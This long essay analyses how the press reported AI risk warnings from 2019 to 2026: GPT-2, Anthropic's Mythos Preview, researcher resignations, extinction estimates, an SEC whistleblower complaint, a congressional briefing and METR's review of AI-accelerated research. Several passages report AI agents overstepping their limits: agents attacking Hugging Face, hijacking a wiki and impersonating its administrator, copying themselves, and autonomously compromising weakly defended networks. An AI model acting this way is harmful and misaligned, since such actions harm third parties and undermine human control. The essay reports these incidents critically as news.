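OpenAI did not use the words "too dangerous" in its announcement of GPT-2. The Guardian's headline that day attributed to the creators the view that the model "may be too dangerous to release", a fair summary, since OpenAI was withholding the model but was unsure whether it should. Slashdot kept "may be" in its headline, *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*. The next day the Independent dropped those words from the headline of Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say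 creators* (2019). The headline of Lee's BBC article, *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI* (2019), called the software "malicious", a word OpenAI had used for what people might do with it.

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model as an experiment and promised to discuss the decision again after six months. It then published the model in stages. When the full version came out in November, The Verge's headline was *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* (2019). A reader would conclude that the company had made a firm claim in February and since abandoned it. The exaggeration in the first headlines made the company look less credible later.

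Anthropic didn't write "too dangerous to release" in its announcement either, but the phrase fits its position better than it fit OpenAI's. The company said that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available and that the model posed more risk than the next one it planned to release. On launch day Fortune (2026) described the company's concern about "unprecedented cybersecurity risks" and explained what the partners would do with the model. MeriTalk accurately reported in its headline that Anthropic was limiting the release "over cyber concerns". *Sam Altman throws shade at Anthropic’s cyber model, Mythos*, a TechCrunch article, reported a claim that the model was "too powerful to be released to the public". This left out Anthropic's aim of releasing similar models once it had better safeguards.

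Journalists then drew quite different stories from the AI Security Institute's test results. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* kept the most important condition, that the networks were weakly defended, in its headline. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* left that condition out of its headline and put in quotation marks a word that does not appear in the institute's report. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the tests backed up Anthropic's claims. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* said that the model "struggles more with complex, real‑world attack chains". The model did succeed less often on the 32-step attack than on the hardest single tasks, where its success rate was 73%, but the institute's main news was that a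 model had completed the long attack at all.

The May results led to a subtler mistake. Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities" a month after its launch. But according to Epoch AI, the institute's April results came from an early internal version, and the stronger version it tested in May was the one Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April.

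## Two Anthropic researchers' warnings in September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were racing towards systems they might not be able to control. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and was staying in his job, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Both men wrote under their own names about the death of everyone on Earth, whereas OpenAI's earlier warning about GPT-2 and Anthropic's about Mythos Preview were company statements about fake text and hacking.

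### What the two men wrote

Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* gives the fullest account of his thread, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Most reports quoted his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

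That sentence is about what other people believe. Coxon named none of them and gave no probability, though the rest of the thread leaves little doubt that he shared their fear. He expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down together. He thought preventing a global race might require costly steps such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

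Hubinger answered that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In a follow-up he added that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

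Coxon and Hubinger both used the word "decade" but meant different periods. Coxon's ends in 2030 at the latest, while Hubinger's runs until September 2036. If Hubinger's 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, though he may not think the risk is even. Coxon reported a belief without giving a number, while Hubinger gave his own number and did not suggest in his reply that his colleagues had agreed on it.

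Coxon also gave a third, earlier date. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He meant that people could lose control of AI by the end of 2027, which could happen without anyone dying by then.

### How two guesses can make 10%

In the quoted passage, Hubinger doesn't explain how he reached his figure. One way is to multiply a guess at the chance that somebody builds superintelligence within the period by a guess at the chance that it kills everyone if they do. Researchers with very different views on these two chances could arrive at the same figure.

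| Researcher | Chance of superintelligence within ten years | Chance that it kills everyone, if built | Chance of extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Chloe | 12.5% | 80% | 10% |

A newspaper that quoted all three would tell its readers that they agreed, even though Ada would raise her estimate only to 12.5% if a company built a superintelligence tomorrow, and Chloe would raise hers to 80%. Chloe therefore has much more reason to oppose building one, while Ada might think better alignment research was enough.

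The full calculation also has to include the chance that AI kills everyone without any superintelligence. If Ben puts that at 0.2%, his total is

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.101,

or 10.1%. Almost all of his risk comes from systems that don't exist yet. Hubinger can likewise think that present models pose little risk and that the next ten years pose a risk above 10%, without contradicting himself.

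The deadline also changes the answer. Suppose Ben sees a 20% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 and thinks any disaster would follow soon after. His estimate of the chance of extinction by then is 20% of 20%, or 4%. A reporter who wrote that Ben saw a 10% chance of extinction "this decade" would have reported two and a half times his actual estimate.

Many of the objections to Hubinger's number concern the first guess. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that AI will speed up AI research much less than people at the leading companies expect. Models now beat humans at mathematics and programming, he writes, but they remain weak in intuition and creativity, and people will still slow the work of building models and deciding how to spend resources. He calls this "lossy self-improvement". He grants that the researchers who expect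 more have repeatedly been right about AI, but their record doesn't guarantee that they are right about what comes next. He considers the chance of extinction too low to be worth discussing, but he wants people to debate cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological disasters.

The American political site Talking Points Memo quoted Gary Marcus's view that Coxon was "exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon", which is also an objection to the first guess. Marcus still found Coxon's account disconcerting and plausible. The site also took up his point that most people inside AI who fear extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. If that is true, it is reason to distrust the second guess, however well those people understand AI.

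### What reporters kept, dropped and merged

Coxon's best-known sentence included no range or condition. He had compressed the claim himself before a journalist saw it, so editors had little to cut. Hubinger's words contained more that editors could remove.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted Hubinger's figure in Fortune on 9 September but left out his view that the risk from present models is low. Axios also left it out of its article on the extinction debate the same week, as did Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a Fortune commentary of 10 September. Several writers quoted the same three sentences from Hubinger and stopped there, so the qualification was probably in a separate post that fewer people saw.

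In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport quoted the first post and tried to work out which AI systems Hubinger meant. He settled on the kind that had carried out hacking attacks over the summer. These programs repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and carry out the answer, with hacking tools, few safeguards and no human supervision for days at a time. Newport argued that companies should stop making these systems more powerful, and could do so with almost no loss of revenue. This may be good advice, but Hubinger had said that present models were not his main worry, and had said what was. Newport also described the engineers as building a weapon that they "likely can't prevent" themselves from deploying by accident, though a chance of more than 10% may still be far from likely. Despite the article's title, neither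 Hubinger nor Coxon had threatened anybody.

Other journalists merged the two men's claims. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), published on 9 September, opened with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade". The third was Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team and had written that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come "in the next few years". Only Coxon had given that "this decade" deadline, and Hubinger's was years later. But Axios printed all three statements directly below the opening, so readers could check it against them. It also told readers that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat, which was much of Hubinger's point in his follow-up.

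On television that evening, the presenter Geoff Bennett attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), he asked what Coxon meant "when he says that there's a roughly 10 percent chance" of AI ending humanity. Coxon's post contained no such number. Bennett's guest, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar, had correctly attributed the figure to "one of their top scientists" a few minutes earlier, but he didn't correct Bennett. By saying "roughly", Bennett also turned Hubinger's minimum into a central estimate. In the same question, though, he explained that the researchers were describing a much more capable future system and not a murderous chatbot, an explanation missing from many newspapers that printed the number correctly.

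Hindustan Times' *We really believe AI could kill all humans* quoted Hubinger's qualification almost in full, but its first paragraph attributed his time frame, "within the next decade", to Coxon. It quoted Coxon's actual words two paragraphs later. The British radio site Gaydio mentioned the low risk from present models in the second sentence of an item about Hubinger alone, so lack of space can't explain why longer articles left it out.

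The Associated Press report was milder than Coxon's post. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade. Coxon had written "the people building AI" and "kill us all". The report misstated his words, but "some" may describe the industry better than he did. Lambert, who has many contacts in the industry, thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share views like Coxon's, but isn't sure they are a majority.

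| Report | Date | Hubinger's view that present risk is low | Treatment of the two claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 9 September | not quoted, but the text explains that the threat isn't imminent | opening sentence gives three people one deadline |
| Nolan, Fortune | 9 September | dropped | kept apart |
| Huamani, Associated Press | 9 September | no mention of Hubinger | Coxon's claim only, softened |
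| PBS News Hour | 9 September | not quoted, but the presenter refers to future systems | presenter gives Hubinger's figure to Coxon |
| Hindustan Times | 9 September | kept | first paragraph gives Coxon Hubinger's period |
| Forlini, Fortune | 10 September | dropped | kept apart |

Some headlines made smaller changes. Forlini's presented the prediction as Coxon's own, which is a fair reading of the whole thread but not of the sentence it came from. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) put its own paraphrase of Hubinger in quotation marks. The paraphrase also hedges twice, since a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will.

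Nolan cut Marks's words "or similarly bad outcomes", the same kind of cut that made AI Impacts' survey question appear to be about extinction alone. She then described the survey's 10% as close to Hubinger's figure. But the survey's question had no time limit and also covered permanent disempowerment, while Hubinger meant the death of all humans within ten years. His estimate is considerably more alarming than the survey's, but a reader of her article would think it ordinary.

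Some reporters gave a fuller account of Coxon's views than he had given in his post, where he wrote flatly that neither company was acting responsibly. In the Journal he called Anthropic's safety work earnest and said that no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Scoop* reported that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would have to in future. His interviewers had time to ask him what he meant, and his answers were more careful than the post, though most people who saw the post will not have read the interviews.

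### Why this resignation spread

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and according to the Journal he went to study poetry. Lichtenberg compared the audiences for their posts with the audience for Coxon's.

| Post | Views on X |
|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
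| Sharma, February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | over 150 million in about two days; later over 170 million |

Coxon's post had about 150 times as many views as Sharma's in roughly the same time. One person can account for several views, but Huamani wrote that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", which would be about one person in eighty on Earth. Lichtenberg wrote of "over 100 million accounts" and told readers that the limits of acceptable opinion had moved, though some of those views must have come from people who thought Coxon was badly wrong.

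Lambert reports that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Journal before he posted. Coxon then gave a series of interviews, including one to Wired, according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026). Whether by chance or not, Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, on the day of the resignation. Lambert says this all looked like a very well-executed media campaign, but he calls it "an opportunistic media coordination" and thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far the post would spread. He also suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to amplify the post. He offers no evidence for this suspicion and describes the practice as normal.

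An exclusive in a national newspaper can help a story start but can't guarantee 100 million views. Lambert's main explanation is that the public had become more receptive. People had been warning about AI for years, he writes, but their warnings had died out. By September 2026 the public was readier to listen, because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and OpenAI had announced a major mathematical result. He also writes that fear sells because it is "the simplest story".

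Forlini also thinks the attack helped, since it gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. She also points to how confident Coxon sounded and how quickly Hubinger backed him. Ramkumar emphasised that Coxon had worked at two leading companies and was quitting the industry. He told PBS that others at Anthropic could easily have distanced themselves from Coxon, but one of its top scientists agreed with him instead.

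Lichtenberg argued that people who already resented the AI industry were readier to believe the worst of it, and he pointed to the political dispute over data centres. Polls showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By the time Coxon posted, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Lichtenberg combined this argument with the idea of an availability cascade, and added that an early post can start a mass change of opinion for reasons as trivial as the platform's timing.

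These explanations are compatible, and a single case isn't enough to measure how much each one contributed. But the hack and the data centres can't fully explain the reaction. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, all better known in the field than Coxon. The hack had already happened and the public already disliked data centres, yet Lichtenberg counts the letter among the earlier episodes that drew nothing like the same reaction.

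Coxon's post differed from the letter in ways that newspapers tend to reward. It came from one man who had given something up, and it said in a few plain words that people might die, while the letter asked for government support for tools. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the words he quotes from Leike are about company priorities and don't mention deaths or a date. That difference alone might explain much of the gap.

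### The turn to Coxon himself

Coxon expected people to question his motives, so he wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt." Many readers thought otherwise, especially after Hubinger replied. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios reported that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. These readings conflict, since the first assumes that he hurt the company and the second that he helped it. It would be unusual to promote a share sale by telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product, but critics of the Mythos announcement had already accused Anthropic of profiting from fear.

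The marketing charge was weaker against Coxon. He told Axios that he had "left before any of my equity vested". Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of the shares in their pay, and he left after four. He gave up a stake that could have been worth a great deal within weeks. But he still had equity in OpenAI, so Ramkumar was wrong to tell PBS that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game". It is hard to say how that stake would influence him, because talk of AI's enormous power might raise OpenAI's value, while the temporary ban he proposed would probably lower it.

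Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, objected that he was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" and had revealed nothing that was not already public. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and said that nobody could correct negligence without specific instances of it. Forlini, who quotes both, wanted emails, screenshots and the names of projects that somebody could shut down.

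They are right that the thread contained no such evidence, but Coxon hadn't claimed to have any, and his remarks to Axios about Anthropic suggest that he had no misconduct to report. He was arguing that the race itself was dangerous, which a person can believe even if everyone involved follows the rules. Forlini's headline also said that Coxon failed to answer what people should do about it. He had mentioned agreements between companies to slow down and a temporary ban on improving models, although he didn't explain how either would work.

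Some people suspected that he was a plant in an organised campaign. Lambert says that factions in the AI world tried to discredit him, using details of his X account among other things, while established researchers who knew him vouched for his sincerity. The newsletter Obsolete dismissed the theories, arguing that no fake grassroots campaign could produce over 100 million views in a day. If one could, it wrote, "the AI industry would have a much better image". This is a good argument that organisers didn't manufacture the whole response, but it doesn't rule out that they helped start it.

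Pirate Wires, a publication about Silicon Valley and politics, later made a more specific allegation. According to Asianet Newsable, Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on media appearances. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after his post. The Fox News presenter Bret Baier had asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, and Coxon had answered, "Not at all." Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires' questions, and the firm does not publicly list him as a client.

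If the report is accurate, Coxon's answer to Baier was misleading at best. He may have thought the question was about his decision to resign and writing the post, and an email about an interview the following day doesn't prove that anyone helped him with those. But an honest answer would have mentioned the firm. Readers who relied on his word about what his colleagues say in private have some reason to trust it less.

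The allegation has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous, and Asianet Newsable notes that Pirate Wires did not dispute his warning. It is ordinary for people who want press coverage to hire a publicist or accept help from one. OpenAI, for example, briefed chosen reporters before it announced GPT-2. The firm's client list also makes it less likely that a single lobby is promoting fear of extinction, since it has included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who had objected to the extinction warnings of 2023.

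### Whether reporters believed too much

Other critics thought the press had been too kind to Coxon and Hubinger. The science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect that a junior researcher had set off a panic by repeating claims that others had made for years, among them Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Ball found "remarkably" little examination of where the two men's claims came from, despite all the articles about them. Reporters assumed that the people who make the technology know best.

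Ball blames this partly on old stories. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, factory-made workers rise up and wipe out humanity, and the *Terminator* films later told a similar story, so audiences already know the story when a researcher warns of a machine uprising. Politicians and journalists also have few means of questioning what technologists claim, and Ball accuses the industry of exploiting this by cultivating an image of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand. A warning that these things could kill everyone supports that image, because only something extraordinary could be so dangerous.

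On this view, a sceptic who disputes Hubinger's 10% and offers 1% has already conceded too much. "The real counter-argument", Ball writes, concerns the framing, not the numbers. Emily Bender made a related objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". If only the people who build AI count as experts on it, then linguists, sociologists and those who study its effects on workers become commentators, quoted briefly for balance. Bender wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the companies' growing power. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that regulations built around "a future fantasy" would lead governments to neglect "the technology in front of us", with its stolen intellectual property, lost jobs and heavy energy use.

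Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, is angrier and more specific about who benefits. He argues that the story of a deadly machine helps companies exaggerate what their software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them from competitors, and distances executives from their own decisions. He says news organisations also benefit, because they can chase clicks without challenging anyone rich or powerful. According to Bode, the New York Times presented Coxon as a brave rebel whose act would "change everything", but nothing had changed two weeks later.

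In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, published on Techdirt, Moody (2026) objected to calling AI agents "rogue". The word makes a good headline, he wrote, but it treats software as a person and hides other important questions. He didn't deny that the incidents were serious. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and impersonated its administrator, and the company apparently knew for months before it told anyone.

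Axios provides some of the best evidence for the complaint. On 9 September its editors told readers that the "vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise", but wrote in the same article that it "seems reckless not to take them seriously", because the people giving them had seen unreleased models. That is a good reason to trust employees about how capable the next model will be and how quickly AI is improving. But a figure like Hubinger's could combine a guess about AI's progress with a guess about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, and seeing a more capable model in testing helps mainly with the first and tells a researcher much less about the second. Few reports asked how Hubinger had reached his number, although that would have been the obvious next question for any other scientist who claimed a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

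Talking Points Memo asked where such estimates come from. Its writer compared them to late-night student talk and to the habits of investors who fund ten implausible start-ups in case one succeeds. He also criticised left-leaning commentators who simply refused to believe the researchers, saying this response suited what they already thought of the industry. He suggested that people think about events between a happy future and extinction, such as a rogue system taking over the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest and locking everybody out. Readers can judge how likely such an event is and what would prevent it, which is harder to do for extinction.

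Some reporters were sceptical. Bennett suggested to Ramkumar that insiders might be raising alarms to shape regulation in their own interest. Ramkumar explained the charge of regulatory capture, named David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as someone who makes it, and gave the counterargument that Coxon had left the company. Forlini's article is largely a demand for evidence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published on the same day as its report on the three researchers, explained that "doom" means extinction to some people and loss of control to others, and included Yann LeCun's scepticism alongside the higher estimates. A senior safety researcher's belief that his employer's industry has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone is also newsworthy, even if he is wrong.

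Some critics changed the warning too. Bode attacked the claim that software was about to go "hyper-sentient", and said that reporters had told the public it already had human-level awareness. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger mentioned sentience in the posts, and their fear doesn't depend on it. Bode also dwelt on Coxon's four months at Anthropic but passed over his time at OpenAI. Bode criticized a Fox News appearance in which Coxon praised Trump's dealmaking and agreed that people had exaggerated the dangers of global warming, and complained that nobody had asked Coxon how he voted. Coxon's climate remarks are a fair reason to doubt his judgment on other scientific questions, but readers would learn nothing about AI from his vote. Ball's point that the claims are old doesn't show that they are false.

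Coxon claimed that the industry plays down the danger in public, whereas the critics assume that it talks the danger up. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, even an accurate report of their public statements understates what they believe, and the press can't be blamed for that because the speakers soften their views before talking to reporters.

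Marks lent this some support when he wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. So did Axios, whose reporters spoke to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". But private fear, however sincere, isn't evidence that the danger is real. Lambert thinks that people at these companies work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Coxon's claim is also hard to refute, because anyone who accepts it can treat a calm public statement as more softening.

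Coxon's claim also has exceptions. Hubinger gave his estimate in public without softening it, and Dario Amodei has made his 25% estimate public. Coxon didn't name the people he had in mind. A reporter could test his claim by asking senior researchers for an estimate on the record, then again with a promise of anonymity, and comparing the answers.

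## Warnings sent to regulators, legislators and evaluators

Coxon and Hubinger published their warnings publicly. Between 2024 and 2026, other people instead took three warnings to a regulator, to members of Congress and to an outside evaluator respectively, but newspapers still reported all three.

### OpenAI staff and the Securities and Exchange Commission

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote AI 2027, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes what followed in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. On 11 May he confirmed online that refusing had put at risk shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth, later estimated at $1.7 million to $2 million. Six days later, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to give up permanently their right to criticise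 the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Piper said OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of her article, and the next day Sam Altman promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

In June one or more anonymous whistleblowers from OpenAI filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC is not responsible for AI safety, but it enforces a rule against contracts that discourage people from reporting possible securities violations to it. It could therefore act on the complaint without first deciding whether AI was dangerous.

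*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), by the whistleblowers' law firm, KKC, summarises their allegations. The firm said OpenAI's agreements banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC, and required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It said staff also had to keep the agreements secret and give up the rewards that Congress offers to whistleblowers. The firm wanted the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell past and current staff about their rights.

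The complaint was about obstacles to warning people, and it gave no probability of a catastrophe. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, did write in a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July, marked "strictly confidential", that advanced AI could "pose an existential risk to humanity". He thought this made the agreements worse. His footnote for the phrase cites a 2023 New York Times article by Cade Metz, whose account of Hinton's departure Hinton had disputed.

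The confidential letter soon became public. The whistleblowers' side sent a copy to Congress, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* says the newspaper obtained it from the office of Chuck Grassley, Republican senator from Iowa. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, an Associated Press story, adds that Grassley's office had received it from "legally protected whistleblowers". KKC issued a press release on 13 July, the day of the Post's story. Its press contact then covered the complaint for a whistleblowing news site in Luskin (2024), *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*.

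The press coverage kept most of the detail. The formal complaint and the whistleblowers' names remained secret, so reporters had no dramatic resignation to write about and described the contracts instead. The Post's headline goes a little further than KKC's list of allegations, which describes terms that could deter staff from reporting dangers but doesn't identify anyone who had tried and been stopped. However, the Post attributed the claim of illegality to the whistleblowers, while KKC stated it as fact.

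The SEC could have investigated and fined OpenAI. Kohn told the Post that the agency had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. AIWI knows of no disclosed action, though the SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential and may have investigated without disclosing it. Kohn had argued that OpenAI's reforms should not spare it a penalty. In 2015 the SEC had sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a similar confidentiality statement, even though KBR agreed to change the wording and contact the employees who had signed it.

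Members of Congress responded more openly. Five senators wrote to Altman. In its reply, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI repeated a promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research and pledged not to enforce the agreements. In a letter that the Post also obtained exclusively, Grassley (2024) asked for the revised contracts, details of any SEC investigations, and the number of employees who had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. His staff had already requested documents and received none, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint of another Post article.

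OpenAI told the Post it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. If so, it made the most important change after Piper's article and before anyone complained to the SEC. The complaint may have contributed to later changes. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy that forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns, and the current version says staff may report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI doubts that the policy's protections are legally binding.

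### Hinton's briefing to members of Congress

On 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon's post, Hinton and other specialists briefed senators and representatives behind closed doors at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Axios had announced the briefing a week earlier. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) named Max Tegmark, who had repeated the "half of AI researchers" claim in Time, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, among the other expected speakers.

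HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) explains that Hinton's closed session at the Capitol was a briefing, not a formal hearing, so nobody testified under oath or kept a transcript. Outsiders therefore can't check how closely the members questioned him, or whether he was more careful in the room than outside it.

Afterwards reporters asked him how long Congress had to put safeguards in place. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he said. As he had on Newsnight a week earlier, he described how predicted timelines had shortened, and said many researchers now expected superintelligence in only a few years. He said AI was already designing better AI and "it is going to get out of control unless we do something".

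The South Korean broadcaster SBS, relying on NBC News, shortened Hinton's warning in its headline *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), which says that without safeguards, control will probably be lost within a year. Hinton had given Congress a year to act, which is different from predicting what will happen in that year. Laws take time to pass and companies take time to comply, so someone who expects to lose control of AI in three years could sensibly tell legislators that they have one year to act. SBS's opening sentence was closer to what Hinton said.

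Hinton's most widely reported remark from the private briefing may have been made outside it. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) placed the remark inside the closed session, but SBS and HuffPost Greece both say he made it to reporters afterwards.

Sanders had invited both parties, but the only Republican who came was John Kennedy of Louisiana. John Thune, who leads the Senate's Republicans, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee considering AI legislation, were absent, although both were already negotiating over AI bills. The people who heard Hinton could propose laws but had much less influence than Thune and Cruz over which ones came to a vote.

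Legislators, like editors, can dramatise a warning. According to SBS, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that only minutes were left to gain meaningful control over AI agents that had begun to copy themselves. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of danger from a superior AI species would be enough to take the matter seriously, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution. By his reasoning, a senator needn't decide whether Hinton's 10% figure is right, because 1% would justify action.

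Sanders announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Kennedy tried to pass a "kill switch" bill meant to stop AI agents from escaping human control. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had proposed that developers keep the technical ability to shut down their most capable models and that the government be able to order a shutdown. Lieu hoped for progress after the November elections.

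It is hard to credit the briefing with any of this. SBS attributes the renewed negotiations to the Hugging Face attack, and Sanders had been warning about AI for years. Two days before the briefing, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described members as divided. That week Cruz said he hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic risks, but that it was still unclear whether the parties could agree. The House then left for the election recess.

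### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Hinton could tell Congress that AI was speeding up the design of better AI, but he had no access to the companies' records. By contrast, four METR researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the material they saw included information on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

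METR concluded that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR's range is wider, presumably to allow for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

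METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that METR saw only "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

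In informal polls, staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reported this as an average and Infobae as a maximum. METR considered the polls very weak evidence and warned that one person's speed-up is not the company's. Suppose that half the work on a project becomes 12 times faster and the other half, such as waiting for a model to finish training, doesn't change. The project then takes

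0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.54

of the original time, so it finishes only about 1.85 times as fast.

METR gave reasons why its main estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress may be slower on messier ones. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said its understanding had changed several times and that it had no confidence in this conclusion.

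Newspapers reported many of these doubts. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, had a section headed "Report was peppered with caveats" and kept the phrase "well specified tasks". Its headline was less fair, because Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down on 12 September, a month into METR's assessment, and most of the acceleration since October 2025 came before his appeal. METR's comparison therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic changed its pace afterwards. Infobae's headline, which says that Anthropic hasn't put the brakes on AI, could mislead readers in the same way.

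Bloggers and researchers went further than METR. Near the top of *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wrote that there were "no clear bottlenecks in the way", a firmer claim than METR's, though he added a few lines later that bottlenecks could still appear. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", and Mother Jones put her words at the top of its article. "Naively" is an important hedge because it means the date comes from extending a trend without considering what might interrupt it.

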